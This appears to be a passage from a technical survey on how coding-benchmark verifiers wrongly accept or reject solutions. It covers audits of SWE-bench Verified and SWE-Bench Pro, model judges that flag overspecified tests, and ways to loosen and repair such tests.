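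*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version of the same idea. Its dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each, and an input is kept only if two known correct solutions agree on it. However, when an input has several valid answers, both solutions may give the same one. If there are two valid answers and independent programmers are equally likely to give either, two solutions will agree half the time, so half of these inputs will stay in the dataset. Thirty solutions would almost never all agree. But if 95% of programmers give the same answer, two solutions will agree about 90% of the time, and even 30 will all agree about 21% of the time. Agreement checks are therefore better at removing tests on which correct solutions split evenly than tests that only an unusual solution would fail.

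*AetherCode* sets the strictest standard, requiring its tests to pass every correct solution and fail every wrong one in a pool of more than 30,000. Sixty-seven experienced contest programmers wrote extra tests to catch wrong solutions that the automatic tests had missed. A smaller team, whose members each held at least three gold medals from a major university contest, then reviewed the tests for all 456 problems, partly because some problems had fewer than 50 wrong solutions, too few for a perfect score to be strong evidence that the tests were good.

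A rule like this is useful for deciding which tests to release, but a perfect score on the programs used to edit the tests is weak evidence of how the tests will perform on new ones. The usual remedy in statistics is to set aside part of the pool, repair the tests using the rest, and measure TPR and TNR on the part set aside. It would be best to set aside whole sources, such as all of one model's solutions, since programs from the same source may share implementation choices.

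### Labels that don't depend on the suspect tests

Fu and colleagues report that their tests have a TPR of 91.4% and a TNR of 87.8%. These figures are hard to interpret because they conflict with the description of how solutions were labelled. Three DeepSeek models wrote solutions to CodeContests problems, and Fu and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it passed the problem's public tests, the old generated tests and their own new tests. Taken literally, this definition guarantees a TPR of 100% for each of the three sets, because every solution counted as correct has passed all of them. The reported TPRs are 71.9% for the public tests, 89.1% for the old generated tests and 91.4% for the new ones, so the actual procedure must have differed from the description.

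The 89.1% is also far above the average that *CodeContests+* implies for the same old dataset. If about 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of 10% or less, the average TPR over problems cannot exceed about 65%. Circular labels would explain some of the difference. Another likely cause is that Fu and colleagues first checked each problem's known solutions against its existing tests, which would tend to remove the problems whose tests reject correct programs.

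Labeling solutions with a different but weak set of tests causes the opposite error. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. The site's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones. Anyone who had labeled all those solutions correct would wrongly conclude that LeetCode's tests falsely reject up to 40% of them.

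Better evidence of correctness can come from several places:

- **An outside judge.** Contest sites have private tests that experts wrote for the purpose. They aren't perfect, and *CodeContests+* mentions an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the main university contest.
- **A proof.** The software-revival study includes a task in which agents write a program that turns hardware descriptions into circuits. Its verifier joins each circuit to the original design and uses a logic solver to look for any input on which they differ. For simple circuits without memory, this covers every possible input.
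- **The way a variant differs from a correct program.** If the tool's documentation gives a default value, leaving the argument out is harmless by definition.
- **A reading of the specification.** For most repository tasks this is the only option. It works best if the reviewers don't know the verdicts, because a red "failed" is likely to colour their reading.

None of these works for every task. When a pool mixes them, the builder should record where each label came from so readers can recompute TPR using only the labels they trust.

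### Two audits of pools and verifiers

VerifierBench and *Veritas* both use official verifiers as the standard for judging agent-written ones, so the researchers first had to decide which official verifiers to trust. Both teams built pools of right and wrong solutions and set conditions that each task had to meet. Yin and colleagues applied six checks:

1. **Replay.** They run the official verifier on every solution and compare its verdict with the label. Where the two disagree, they settle the matter by reading the task's requirements.
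2. **Repeatability.** They run it again from the same starting state, and the verdict must not change.
3. **Provenance.** Every recorded verdict must point to the exact solution and the exact version of the verifier that produced it.
4. **Consistency.** Two solutions that look identical to the verifier must not have opposite labels.
5. **Trivial verifiers.** The pool must expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference.
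6. **Mutation testing.** They alter one check in the official verifier, and at least one solution in the pool must then receive a different verdict.

*Veritas* uses five "gates", which overlap with these checks.

| What the condition establishes | VerifierBench | *Veritas* |
|---|---|---|
| The reference passes | Replay | Gate 1 |
| The pool has programs that pass and programs that fail | Trivial verifiers | Gate 2 |
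| The pool exposes a verifier that accepts only the reference | Trivial verifiers | No gate |
| The pool exposes a missing check | Mutation testing | Gate 3 |
| A person has resolved every mismatch between label and verdict | Replay | Gate 4 |
| Verdicts stay the same when repeated | Repeatability | Gate 5 |

After the audits, Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their 267 original tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the code that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Three SWE-bench tasks had verifiers that incorrectly parsed the characters `<-` in the test output as a test status and gave full credit to an empty report, so an empty patch could pass. Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the rules for default arguments.

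*Veritas* tested the official verifier on 146 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using correct solutions, solutions with one missing or slightly wrong step, and runs that did nothing. The verifier judged all of these correctly on 89 tasks. It accepted at least one of the slightly wrong solutions on 33 tasks, and gave full marks for doing nothing on another 23.

Nearly all of these faults are false acceptances, but the pools were much better at finding false acceptances than false rejections, so this doesn't show that official verifiers rarely reject valid work. On SWE-bench Verified, the *Veritas* pool had only the reference patch, an empty patch and, for most tasks, the reference with one added line removed. None of these is a valid alternative, so the pool could not have exposed an overspecified test. A task like django-16667 would pass the first two gates, since its reference passes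 and an empty patch fails. On τ²-bench, the pool included two harmless variants per task, made by changes such as adding a read-only query, and no official verifier rejected them. This suggests that the verifiers tolerate harmless extra steps, but it is little evidence that they accept other routes to the same result.

Yin and colleagues' pool is better in this respect, because it contains real alternatives and the fifth check requires at least one. But although a single cosmetic variant is enough to expose a verifier that accepts only an exact copy of the reference, a verifier that requires one particular error message would pass the same check. The mutation tests mostly remove or weaken conditions, which shows whether the wrong solutions in the pool are varied enough. To test whether the correct solutions are, a builder could add an unjustified condition to the verifier, such as a fixed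 output order, and see whether any correct program fails. If none does, the pool could not have detected that condition in the original verifier either.

*Veritas* also excluded half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks it tried. The reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of them, the run gave no verdict on ten, and the environment wouldn't build for one. The researchers attribute these failures to their own setup. They are probably right in most cases, but a test that passes the reference only on its author's computer may be checking something the task never mentioned, so some of the 22 would be worth reading.

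Neither team treats its audit as proof. *Veritas* describes certification as necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only the solutions the researchers built. Yin and colleagues warn that a label and a verdict can agree but both be wrong.

### When independent programs agree against the reference

A builder who has only failed programs and no labels can still learn from them. If several programs that were written separately give the same answer and the reference gives a different one, the software-revival study advises looking for a fault in the benchmark. The researchers could check for this in runs they already had, and it led to three investigations, through which they found the unexplained factor in their currency conversion and the controller that ran one scan late.

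A program can usually be wrong in many ways, so three programs with unrelated bugs are unlikely to produce logs that match byte for byte. When the logs do match, something must have led the programs to the same answer. By contrast, three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed the study's circuit-simulation task, but mostly on different circuits, and only two circuits were ones that all three got wrong. Scattered failures like these suggest separate bugs, although the researchers caution that the pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

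Programs can also agree on a wrong value. In one case, four programs gave the same value and the reference gave a different one, but the reference was correct. The value depended on the area of a polygon whose edges crossed each other. The code that generated the expected answer repaired the polygon before measuring it, but the grading code did not.

This can matter a lot for a bow-tie shape, such as the polygon with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2), joined in that order. The standard formula for a polygon's area gives 0, because it counts one half of the bow-tie as positive and the other as negative. A program that first splits the shape into two triangles at the crossing point gets 2, because each triangle has an area of 1. Both calculations are correct under their own definition of area.

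If the researchers had gone by majority vote, they would have replaced a correct reference value with a wrong one. They now check that the code producing the expected value and the code grading submissions compute the same quantity before they call the reference wrong. The programs may also agree because the models share a mistake, which is more likely if the models come from the same company or learned from the same public code. A human solution or a hand calculation is the simplest way to tell these cases apart.

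## Finding overspecified tests by reading the task

Most repository tasks have no pool of correct programs, or only one whose labels come from the tests under suspicion. A reviewer can still compare the specification with the tests, in three steps:

1. List everything that the tests require of a submission.
2. Mark each requirement as stated, conventional or open.
3. For each open requirement, describe a reasonable fix that would break it.

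The instructions that Aggarwal and Hu give their model judges follow these steps, and a person can use them just as well. Besides expected values, the list should include every function, class and field the tests use, every input they supply, and every type, order and message they check. It should also include anything the tests replace with a stand-in (a "mock"), because such a test works only if the fix uses the replaced part.

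A requirement is stated if the reviewer can quote the sentence that imposes it. It is conventional if the specification doesn't mention it but the existing code or common practice leaves only one sensible choice, and the reviewer should be able to name the convention. Requirements that are neither stated nor conventional are open.

A stated requirement can cover inputs that the specification doesn't mention. *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, distinguishes hidden test instances, which are fair, from hidden requirements, which are not. If a specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON files, the tests can fairly include a JSON file that the solver has never seen. But they should not require YAML support when the specification requires only JSON and CSV.

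Here is the list for the two original `dedupe` tests:

| What the tests require | Mark | A reasonable fix that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A function called `dedupe` | Stated | None |
| Each number appears once | Stated | None |
| An error if a value is missing | Stated | None |
| The error is a `ValueError` | Conventional | None |
| The message has one exact wording | Open | A message that gives the position of the gap |
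| The numbers keep their original order | Open | Returning the numbers sorted |
| The function returns a new list | Open | Removing the duplicates from the list it was given |

The last row is easy to overlook. "Removes duplicates from a list" could describe a function that changes the list it receives and returns nothing, as Python's `list.sort` does. Many reviewers would call returning a new list conventional, but they first have to notice that the test requires it.

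The third step keeps a reviewer from flagging every detail that the specification leaves out. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions exclude contrived fixes, fixes that ignore part of the specification, and fixes that repair only the exact example in the bug report. But if a test rejects a reasonable fix, the judge must flag the test even if most developers would have made the same choice as its author.

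The task django-12308 shows the steps on real code. Django's admin pages displayed the contents of a JSON field as a Python dictionary instead of valid JSON. The tests require valid JSON for ordinary values, as the issue states. They also require a dictionary with a tuple key, which JSON cannot represent, to appear in Python's own notation. The issue leaves this behavior open. A fix that calls the field's `prepare_value` method, as the issue proposes, raises an error on the tuple key and fails the tests.

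The boundary between conventional and open is less clear. The judges' instructions include an invented bug report in which `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0. The tests check that case and also require `round_half(-2.5)` to return −3.0, which the instructions present as the only reasonable reading. But JavaScript's built-in `Math.round` turns 2.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −2, so a developer could fix the reported bug by following an established convention and still fail. If the example answer in a carefully written prompt is open to argument, reviewers will disagree about real tasks too.

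### Checking names automatically

A program can do part of the first two steps by extracting every name that the tests import or call and searching for it in the specification and the existing code. A name that appears in neither is probably open. This check would catch `get_annotation` in the pylint task. *AInsteinBench* used a similar extraction to add required names to its task descriptions.

Searching for quoted strings and numbers in the same way would catch "0-0-0", but it would also produce many false alarms, because the correct answer to a calculation rarely appears in the task description.

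Hidden tests can fail to compile because the task never stated a name they need, or because the agent didn't use a name it was given. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software features over several stages, agents failed the evaluation tests in 1,304 stages. The hidden tests did not compile in 236 of these, and the agent's code was responsible in 228. Most of those 228 failures came from mismatched interfaces, such as a missing name or the wrong parameter type. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% were in an earlier stage's, but the agents had not used them. A reviewer should therefore search the current and earlier specifications for a missing name before blaming the test.

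### Human audits of SWE-bench

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, the largest published human review of this kind. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They had time to study each codebase, though they were not necessarily experts in the projects.

Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the evaluation tests might reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the fault was serious enough to discard the task. The most severe of the three ratings counted, so one developer could remove a task.

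This procedure flagged 61.1% of tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. In total, it removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the about 540 that remained.

The 61.1% is probably too high as an estimate of overspecified tests. If each developer wrongly flagged 15% of fair tasks, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of the three would flag 39% of fair tasks. OpenAI described the filter as probably overzealous but accepted such errors because it wanted a clean set and had more tasks than it needed. Applying a much stricter standard to the same ratings, Aggarwal and Hu found only 112 of the 1,699 tasks (6.6%) where all three developers called the tests unfair, rated the issue clear and recorded no other major problem. That figure is surely too low, because vague issues and unfair tests often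 occur together.

Even so, the filter missed many faults. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Fault found | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
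| Wide tests, which check functions the task does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The `get_annotation` task is OpenAI's example of narrow tests, and the SymPy task whose tests cover three fixes is its example of wide ones. OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct submissions. The breakdown supports this most clearly for the 54.3% of audited tasks with narrow or wide tests. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults that may have been in the tests or in the problem descriptions.

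The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests make solvers fail, so choosing tasks that solvers fail also selects for unfair tests. This effect can be strong. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 highest-ranked public submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If a share *r* of the other 362 tasks is also faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is

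(82 + 362*r*) / 500.

If *r* is 5%, this comes to about 20%. An *r* of about 10% would give the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu report for all 500 tasks. So the two studies roughly agree, although 59% and 23% look very different.

Auditing only the tasks that models fail also misses unfair tests that models pass from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

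### Audits of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro should be less prone to overspecified tests because each of its 731 public tasks comes with a list of requirements and a description of any new interface, in addition to the problem statement.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit nevertheless found widespread faults. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately.

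In the first review, AI agents worked inside each task's repository and could run the tests, study nearby code and examine failed attempts. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the second review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

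"Broken" covers four kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The first two kinds can both describe an overspecified test, depending on whether the auditor blames the test or the prompt. OpenAI says it used to call them narrow and wide tests. Low-coverage tests have the opposite fault because they can accept invalid programs.

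Low coverage also explains most of the gap between the two reviews. It was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Subtracting those tasks lowers the engineers' figure to about 25% and the agents' to about 23%. The subtraction is rough because a task could have several faults, but it suggests that the two reviews largely agreed on how many tasks were unfair to solvers.

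These figures count the other 445 tasks as sound, although neither group reviewed them. If the filter missed faults in a tenth of those tasks, the total would rise by about six percentage points.

Two months earlier, the company Datacurve had audited the same benchmark by judging patches instead of tasks. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each, for a total of 900 attempts. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. By this standard, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The rates for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, were 1.1% and 0.3%.

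Some of this difference is plausible, because DeepSWE's tasks are original and, as Epoch AI explains, each has a hand-written verifier that checks observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation. But Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and any mistakes by the judge model affect all four rates. It is also unclear whether the 24% is a share of the correct patches or of all patches. We can derive a true positive rate from it, 76%, only if it is a share of the correct patches.

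The 900 attempts also involve only 30 sets of tests, so the margin of error on the 24% could be as much as 15 percentage points.

The benchmark's maintainers published their own audit in October in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They combined two automated audits. In the first, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed the flags. It flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether the solver or the task was to blame for each failure. It flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which the first audit had also flagged.

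One task in the second audit comes from the security scanner vuls. Its instructions were to fall back on the name of an application's directory. Two of the agent setups did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test requires `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step missing from the instructions. A reviewer who reads only the test could easily miss this because `Sample` looks like a natural name for the program, but the mismatch becomes obvious when a solver follows the instructions and returns a different name.

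Twenty-three engineers then checked every flag and found that 45 of the 200 tasks had been wrongly flagged, most often on the grounds that the instructions gave away the solution.

The main fault in 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, was a test requirement that the task didn't state. The engineers discarded 22 of these tasks and repaired 119. Only 25 of the repairs came from confirmed audit flags, while the other 94 came from a final review of the whole benchmark. So the two automated audits led to at most 47 of the 141 findings, or a third. This share probably understates how well the audits worked, because most of the repairs added a short statement of something the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or signature, which some solvers may have been able to infer. Still, the result shows the risk of assuming a task is sound because an automated audit didn't flag it.

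### Model judges with a measured error rate

In a November 2026 study, Aggarwal and Hu look only for overspecified tests and measure how often their judges are right. They rate each task on a four-point scale.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes, almost word for word | Running the expression from the bug report |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | Requiring a standard exception type |
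| 3 | The tests check visible behaviour but accept only one of several valid choices | Requiring an exact error message |
| 4 | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix | Requiring the integer 255 in a form's internal data |

The most overspecified assertion determines the score. Scores of 1 and 2 count as fine, and scores of 3 and 4 count as overspecified.

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate every task separately. They see the specification, the changes to the test files and the names of the evaluation tests, but not the repository or the reference solution. A task's score is the lower of the two ratings, so it is flagged only if both models give it at least 3. Judging all the tasks in the study cost $94, or about seven cents per task.

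Aggarwal and Hu measured accuracy on tasks from earlier work that were already known to be overspecified or fine. The overspecified examples are 112 tasks that annotators unanimously criticized in OpenAI's 2024 review and 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another group had revised because the tests were too narrow. The fine examples are 157 tasks from Verified that all three of OpenAI's annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved with patches that differed from one another.

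Aggarwal and Hu used 40% of these tasks to develop the prompt, then froze it and scored the remaining 206 once. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks in that group (89%) and four of the other 94 (4%). They flagged 97% of the overspecified tasks from OpenAI's review but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu link the difference to SWE-Bench Pro's longer specifications, which state more of what the tests check.

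Claude alone scored exactly the same as the two judges together. Since the pair can only flag tasks that Claude flags, the two sets of flags must have been identical. GPT alone found 94% of the overspecified tasks but also flagged 18% of the fine ones, and adding Claude removed most of those false alarms. A benchmark builder cannot know in advance which judge will raise fewer false alarms, which is a reason to use two.

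The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The flagged tasks in Pro also tended to have more serious problems, with 45% scoring 4, compared with 33% in Verified. Rates varied widely between projects, ranging in Pro from 20% for tutanota, an email service, to 46% for teleport, a tool for secure access to servers.

The results of coding agents give these flags some support. On average, the top 30 Verified submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The judges flagged harder tasks more often, but difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. The judges might still be detecting some other feature of tasks that agents fail, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded failed patches.

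The validation tasks were unusually clear cases, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary tasks. Consistent with this, the judges agreed with each other more on the 206 validation tasks (kappa of 0.82) than on each of the full benchmarks (about 0.6).

The correction for an imperfect verifier also works for an imperfect judge, but the corrected estimate depends heavily on the share of fine tasks that the judges wrongly flag. If the judges catch 97% of overspecified Verified tasks and wrongly flag 4% of fine ones, a flag rate of 23% implies that about 21% are overspecified. If they wrongly flag 15% of fine tasks, the same flag rate implies only about 10%.

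The judges flagged 35% of Pro tasks. If their recall was 78% and their false-flag rate was the same 4%, the true rate would be about 42%. But Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks that they knew to be fine, so nobody has measured the false-flag rate on Pro.

### Showing the judge the reference solution

A judge who sees the reference solution can trace an odd expected value to the line of code that produced it, but may also start to treat that solution as the natural one. Aggarwal and Hu tested both possibilities on the 138 tasks they had used to develop the prompt.

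| Version | Overspecified tasks flagged | Fine tasks flagged | Kappa between judges | Flags changed from first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, first run | 61 of 75 | 2 of 63 | 0.78 | none |
| Full prompt, repeated | 60 of 75 | 3 of 63 | 0.77 | 6 |
| Reference solution added | 65 of 75 | 3 of 63 | 0.87 | 5 |
| One-paragraph prompt | 54 of 75 | 4 of 63 | 0.78 | 9 |

Adding the reference changed five flags, and repeating the first run changed six, so any effect on accuracy was too small to detect with this many tasks. The two judges agreed more often with the reference, and the number of tasks on which their scores differed by two or more points fell from ten to five. This is an improvement only if they agree on the right answer, and they could also agree more because both anchored on the same solution.

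Aggarwal and Hu left out the reference solution, which seems sensible for a first reading. A reviewer could still consult it afterwards to find where a suspicious requirement came from, as OpenAI's engineers did with the automated analysis.

The short prompt named the four scores without defining them. With it, the models caught fewer overspecified tasks, mainly because GPT missed more of the ones from Pro. They still caught 72%, so the method gets much of its accuracy from the models rather than from the detailed instructions.

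### Other automated auditors

Aggarwal and Hu compare their method with several earlier tools but didn't run any of them on the same tasks. SPICE, a tool from 2025, uses a language model to reproduce the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 review. On 110 tasks, it matched the annotators' majority rating of the issue 87.3% of the time, but their rating of the tests only 68.5% of the time. Its scale groups tests that are too narrow with tests that are too broad, so you can't tell from a bad rating whether a test should be looser or stricter.

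PAIChecker (2026) looks for mismatches between an issue and the pull request that resolved it, and finds them in 13.6% of Verified tasks. One of its five patterns, "Unspecified Literal", covers tests that require an exact value the issue never mentions. This pattern would include the "0-0-0" task, but not a test that requires a list to be in a particular order or calls a private function. The 13.6% and Aggarwal and Hu's 23% therefore measure problems that only partly overlap.

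Task Verification Bench tests auditors on defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. The usual way of measuring recall credits an auditor for flagging a defective task even if it names the wrong defect, so an auditor that reported a problem with the documentation of every task would have a recall of 100%. The paper finds that this method can overstate an auditor's recall by up to 54 percentage points.

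The same problem could inflate Aggarwal and Hu's 89%, because they count a task as detected when both judges flag it, whatever their reasons. The inflation is probably smaller, since the judges look for only one kind of fault and flagged few of the tasks that were fine. But the two judges could still object to different assertions, and one or both could be wrong. A fairer count would require at least one judge to name the assertion that the human auditors criticized.

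### Why the audits report different rates

| Audit | Tasks examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks | One of three annotators found the tests unfair | 61.1% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | A serious fault in the tests or description | 59.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 Verified tasks | Both judges scored the tests 3 or 4 | 23% |
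| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | 286 suspicious Pro tasks | Any of four faults | 27.4% of all 731 |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | The same 286 tasks | Any of four faults | 34.1% of all 731 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 Pro tasks | Both judges scored the tests 3 or 4 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 Pro tasks | An unstated test requirement was the main fault | 19% |
| Datacurve | 900 attempts on 30 random Pro tasks | The tests rejected a patch that a judge model called correct | 24% |

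The last row counts patches and the others count tasks. Some overspecified tests reject far more patches than others, so the last row's figure could differ from the rest even if every auditor agreed about every test.

Definitions explain much of the remaining variation. Aggarwal and Hu allow tests to enforce conventional requirements. The engineers in Dan and colleagues' audit followed a stricter rule, under which the instructions must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks. Their rate is lower, though a stricter rule should produce more findings, partly because they count each task once, under its main fault. Engineers had also already revised the 387 tasks that an earlier automated audit flagged before the later audits began. All 119 repairs in the count come from the later stages, so the 19% seems to leave out earlier fixes.

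The rule for combining judges' opinions can matter as much as the definition. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges both flagged 117 Verified tasks, and another 87 were flagged by only one of them. If one vote were enough to flag a task, as in OpenAI's 2024 review, the rate would rise from 23% to 41%.

Someone selecting tasks for a new benchmark can accept losing some good ones, and should let any reviewer reject a task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark made of chains of coding tasks, has three models from different families read each specification beside the hidden tests and the existing code, and all three must find the specification adequate. Someone estimating how many tasks in an existing benchmark are faulty, or deciding which tests to rewrite, has more reason to require reviewers to agree that a task is faulty.

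Reviewers also differ in whether they can see the repository. A judge without it may mistake an existing function for a name that the solver has to guess, or miss a project convention that resolves an ambiguity in the task. Access to the code should remove some of these false flags. It can also reveal new faults, as in the date-picker task, where the project's own convention contradicts the test. OpenAI gave its agents the repository so that they could separate ordinary ambiguity from requirements that no solver could infer. Leaving out low-coverage tests, the agents found about 23% of Pro tasks faulty, compared with 35% for Aggarwal and Hu's judges, who didn't have the repository. Repository access may explain the lower rate, but OpenAI's agents also saw only the tasks that had failed an initial filter. Running the same judges on the same tasks with and without the repository would show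 whether access lowers the rate.

All of these auditors read the tests, which gives them an advantage over the solver. Once a reviewer knows that the answer is `Sample`, a vague instruction can seem to imply it. *BOBA*'s three reviewers unanimously accepted 575 specifications that no agent had solved without seeing the tests. These tasks may just be hard, and a separate review had also judged them fair. But the people or models that wrote and approved the specifications had seen the hidden tests, so the paper acknowledges that the specifications and tests are not independent.

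To reduce this hindsight, a reviewer can first read only the specification and the repository, and list the choices a solver would have to make. The reviewer then checks which of those choices the tests constrain. If the test for `dedupe` requires a particular order and the reviewer has already written "order: could keep or sort", it is harder to decide that the order was obvious.

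## Confirming and repairing an overspecified test

A reviewer who reads a test and flags it as overspecified is predicting that it will reject some reasonable fix. To check this, a benchmark builder can loosen only the suspect requirement and rerun patches that previously failed. Any patch that failed only because of that requirement should now pass.

Aggarwal and Hu tried this on the SWE-bench Verified tasks that both of their judges flagged. They took the failed patches from the 30 highest-ranked public submissions and kept those that failed at least one evaluation test but no regression test, because a patch that breaks existing behaviour has other problems. On the flagged tasks, 90% of failed patches met this condition, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. This left 2,186 patches covering 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

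### Loosening the tests and regrading old patches

Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests. It had access to the specification, the tests, the reference solution and the judges' explanations, but not the patches, so it couldn't tailor a test to accept a particular one. It was told to loosen only checks on behavior that the specification leaves open, and to decline to edit if it disagreed with the judges. It could not add, rename or delete tests.

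The researchers accepted the loosened tests only if they met three conditions:

1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the unfixed code.
2. The reference solution passes every evaluation and regression test.
3. Patches that solved the task under the original tests still solve it.

The first condition rules out tests that accept everything. The other two catch edits that accidentally break a test or add a requirement. The model produced valid loosened tests for 93 tasks, changing a median of 11 lines, and declined the other 15 because it classified the tests as matching the specification.

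Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. This rate is lower than the 72% mentioned earlier because it includes the 15 declined tasks, where every patch is counted as still failing. In django-11790, the loosened test looks for `maxlength="255"` in the web page instead of the integer 255 in the form's internal data, and 22 of the 23 failed patches pass it.

Loosening even a fair test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the procedure under other conditions, including on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged.

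| Tasks | Judges' explanations shown | Model may decline | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | yes | yes | 93 | 61% |
| 108 flagged | no | yes | 82 | 49% |
| 79 unflagged | no | no | 76 | 29% |
| 79 unflagged | no | yes | 0 | 0% |

The forced loosening in the third row shows how many patches pass just because a test got weaker. The gap between 61% and 29% is uncertain, with a range of 14 to 50 percentage points, but weaker tests alone are unlikely to explain all of it. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 patches that passed in this control. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each. In four of the tasks, those patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the loosened tests were accepting patches that the original tests had correctly rejected.

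The second and fourth rows use the same prompt on both groups, without the judges' explanations. The gap remains, at 49% against 0%, so the explanations didn't create it. However, no patch's verdict can change if the model declines every task, so the 0% reflects only its judgment that the tests were fair. That model was also one of the two judges, so it was partly repeating its earlier judgment.

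A patch that now passes may still be wrong in the part that the test no longer checks. The three conditions don't prevent this, because they allow any amount of loosening as long as the test still fails the unfixed code. In pylint-4661, the loosened test accepts almost any absolute path that names pylint, except the old folder or a path directly inside the home directory. All 30 patches that had failed now pass, including one that uses the location named in the issue. But a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, though nothing in the issue supports that location.

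In django-12308, the loosened tests drop the dictionary with a tuple key, and all 20 patches that had failed now pass, including one that follows the issue's proposal and raises an error on that key. Accepting that patch seems right, since JSON can't represent the key, but someone has to decide that. Aggarwal and Hu treat their totals as an upper bound on how much correct work the original tests rejected. A builder who repeats the experiment should read a sample of the patches whose verdicts change, starting with tasks where many change at once.

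### Choosing a repair

Once a reviewer has confirmed the fault, there are five ways to repair it.

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the assertion | The test checks a real requirement too narrowly | Wrong programs may pass |
| Use an output checker or test a property | Many results are valid, and a program can recognise them | The checker may have its own mistakes |
| Add the requirement to the specification | The detail matters to users, or solvers need it to connect to other code | The task changes, and the text may give away the solution |
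| Drop the test | It checks something the task never asks for | Part of the task may go unchecked |
| Write tests for each submission | The solver is free to choose the interface | Grading costs more and verdicts may vary |

Loosening is the smallest change. For `dedupe`, it means ignoring the order of the output and the wording of the error:

```python
def test_duplicates():
    assert sorted(dedupe([3, 1, 3, 2])) == [1, 2, 3]

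def test_missing():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        dedupe([1, None])
```

The sorting program now passes both tests, and a program that returns the list unchanged still fails the first. The incorrect program that checks for a missing value only at the end of the list still passes, because loosening a test can't remove a false acceptance.

The specification also requires a "clear" error, but the new test doesn't check for clarity. It could require a non-empty message, but it's hard to make the check much stricter without prescribing the solver's wording. *Relic* gives a similar example: a requirement to produce an error log doesn't justify a test that accepts only one unpublished string.

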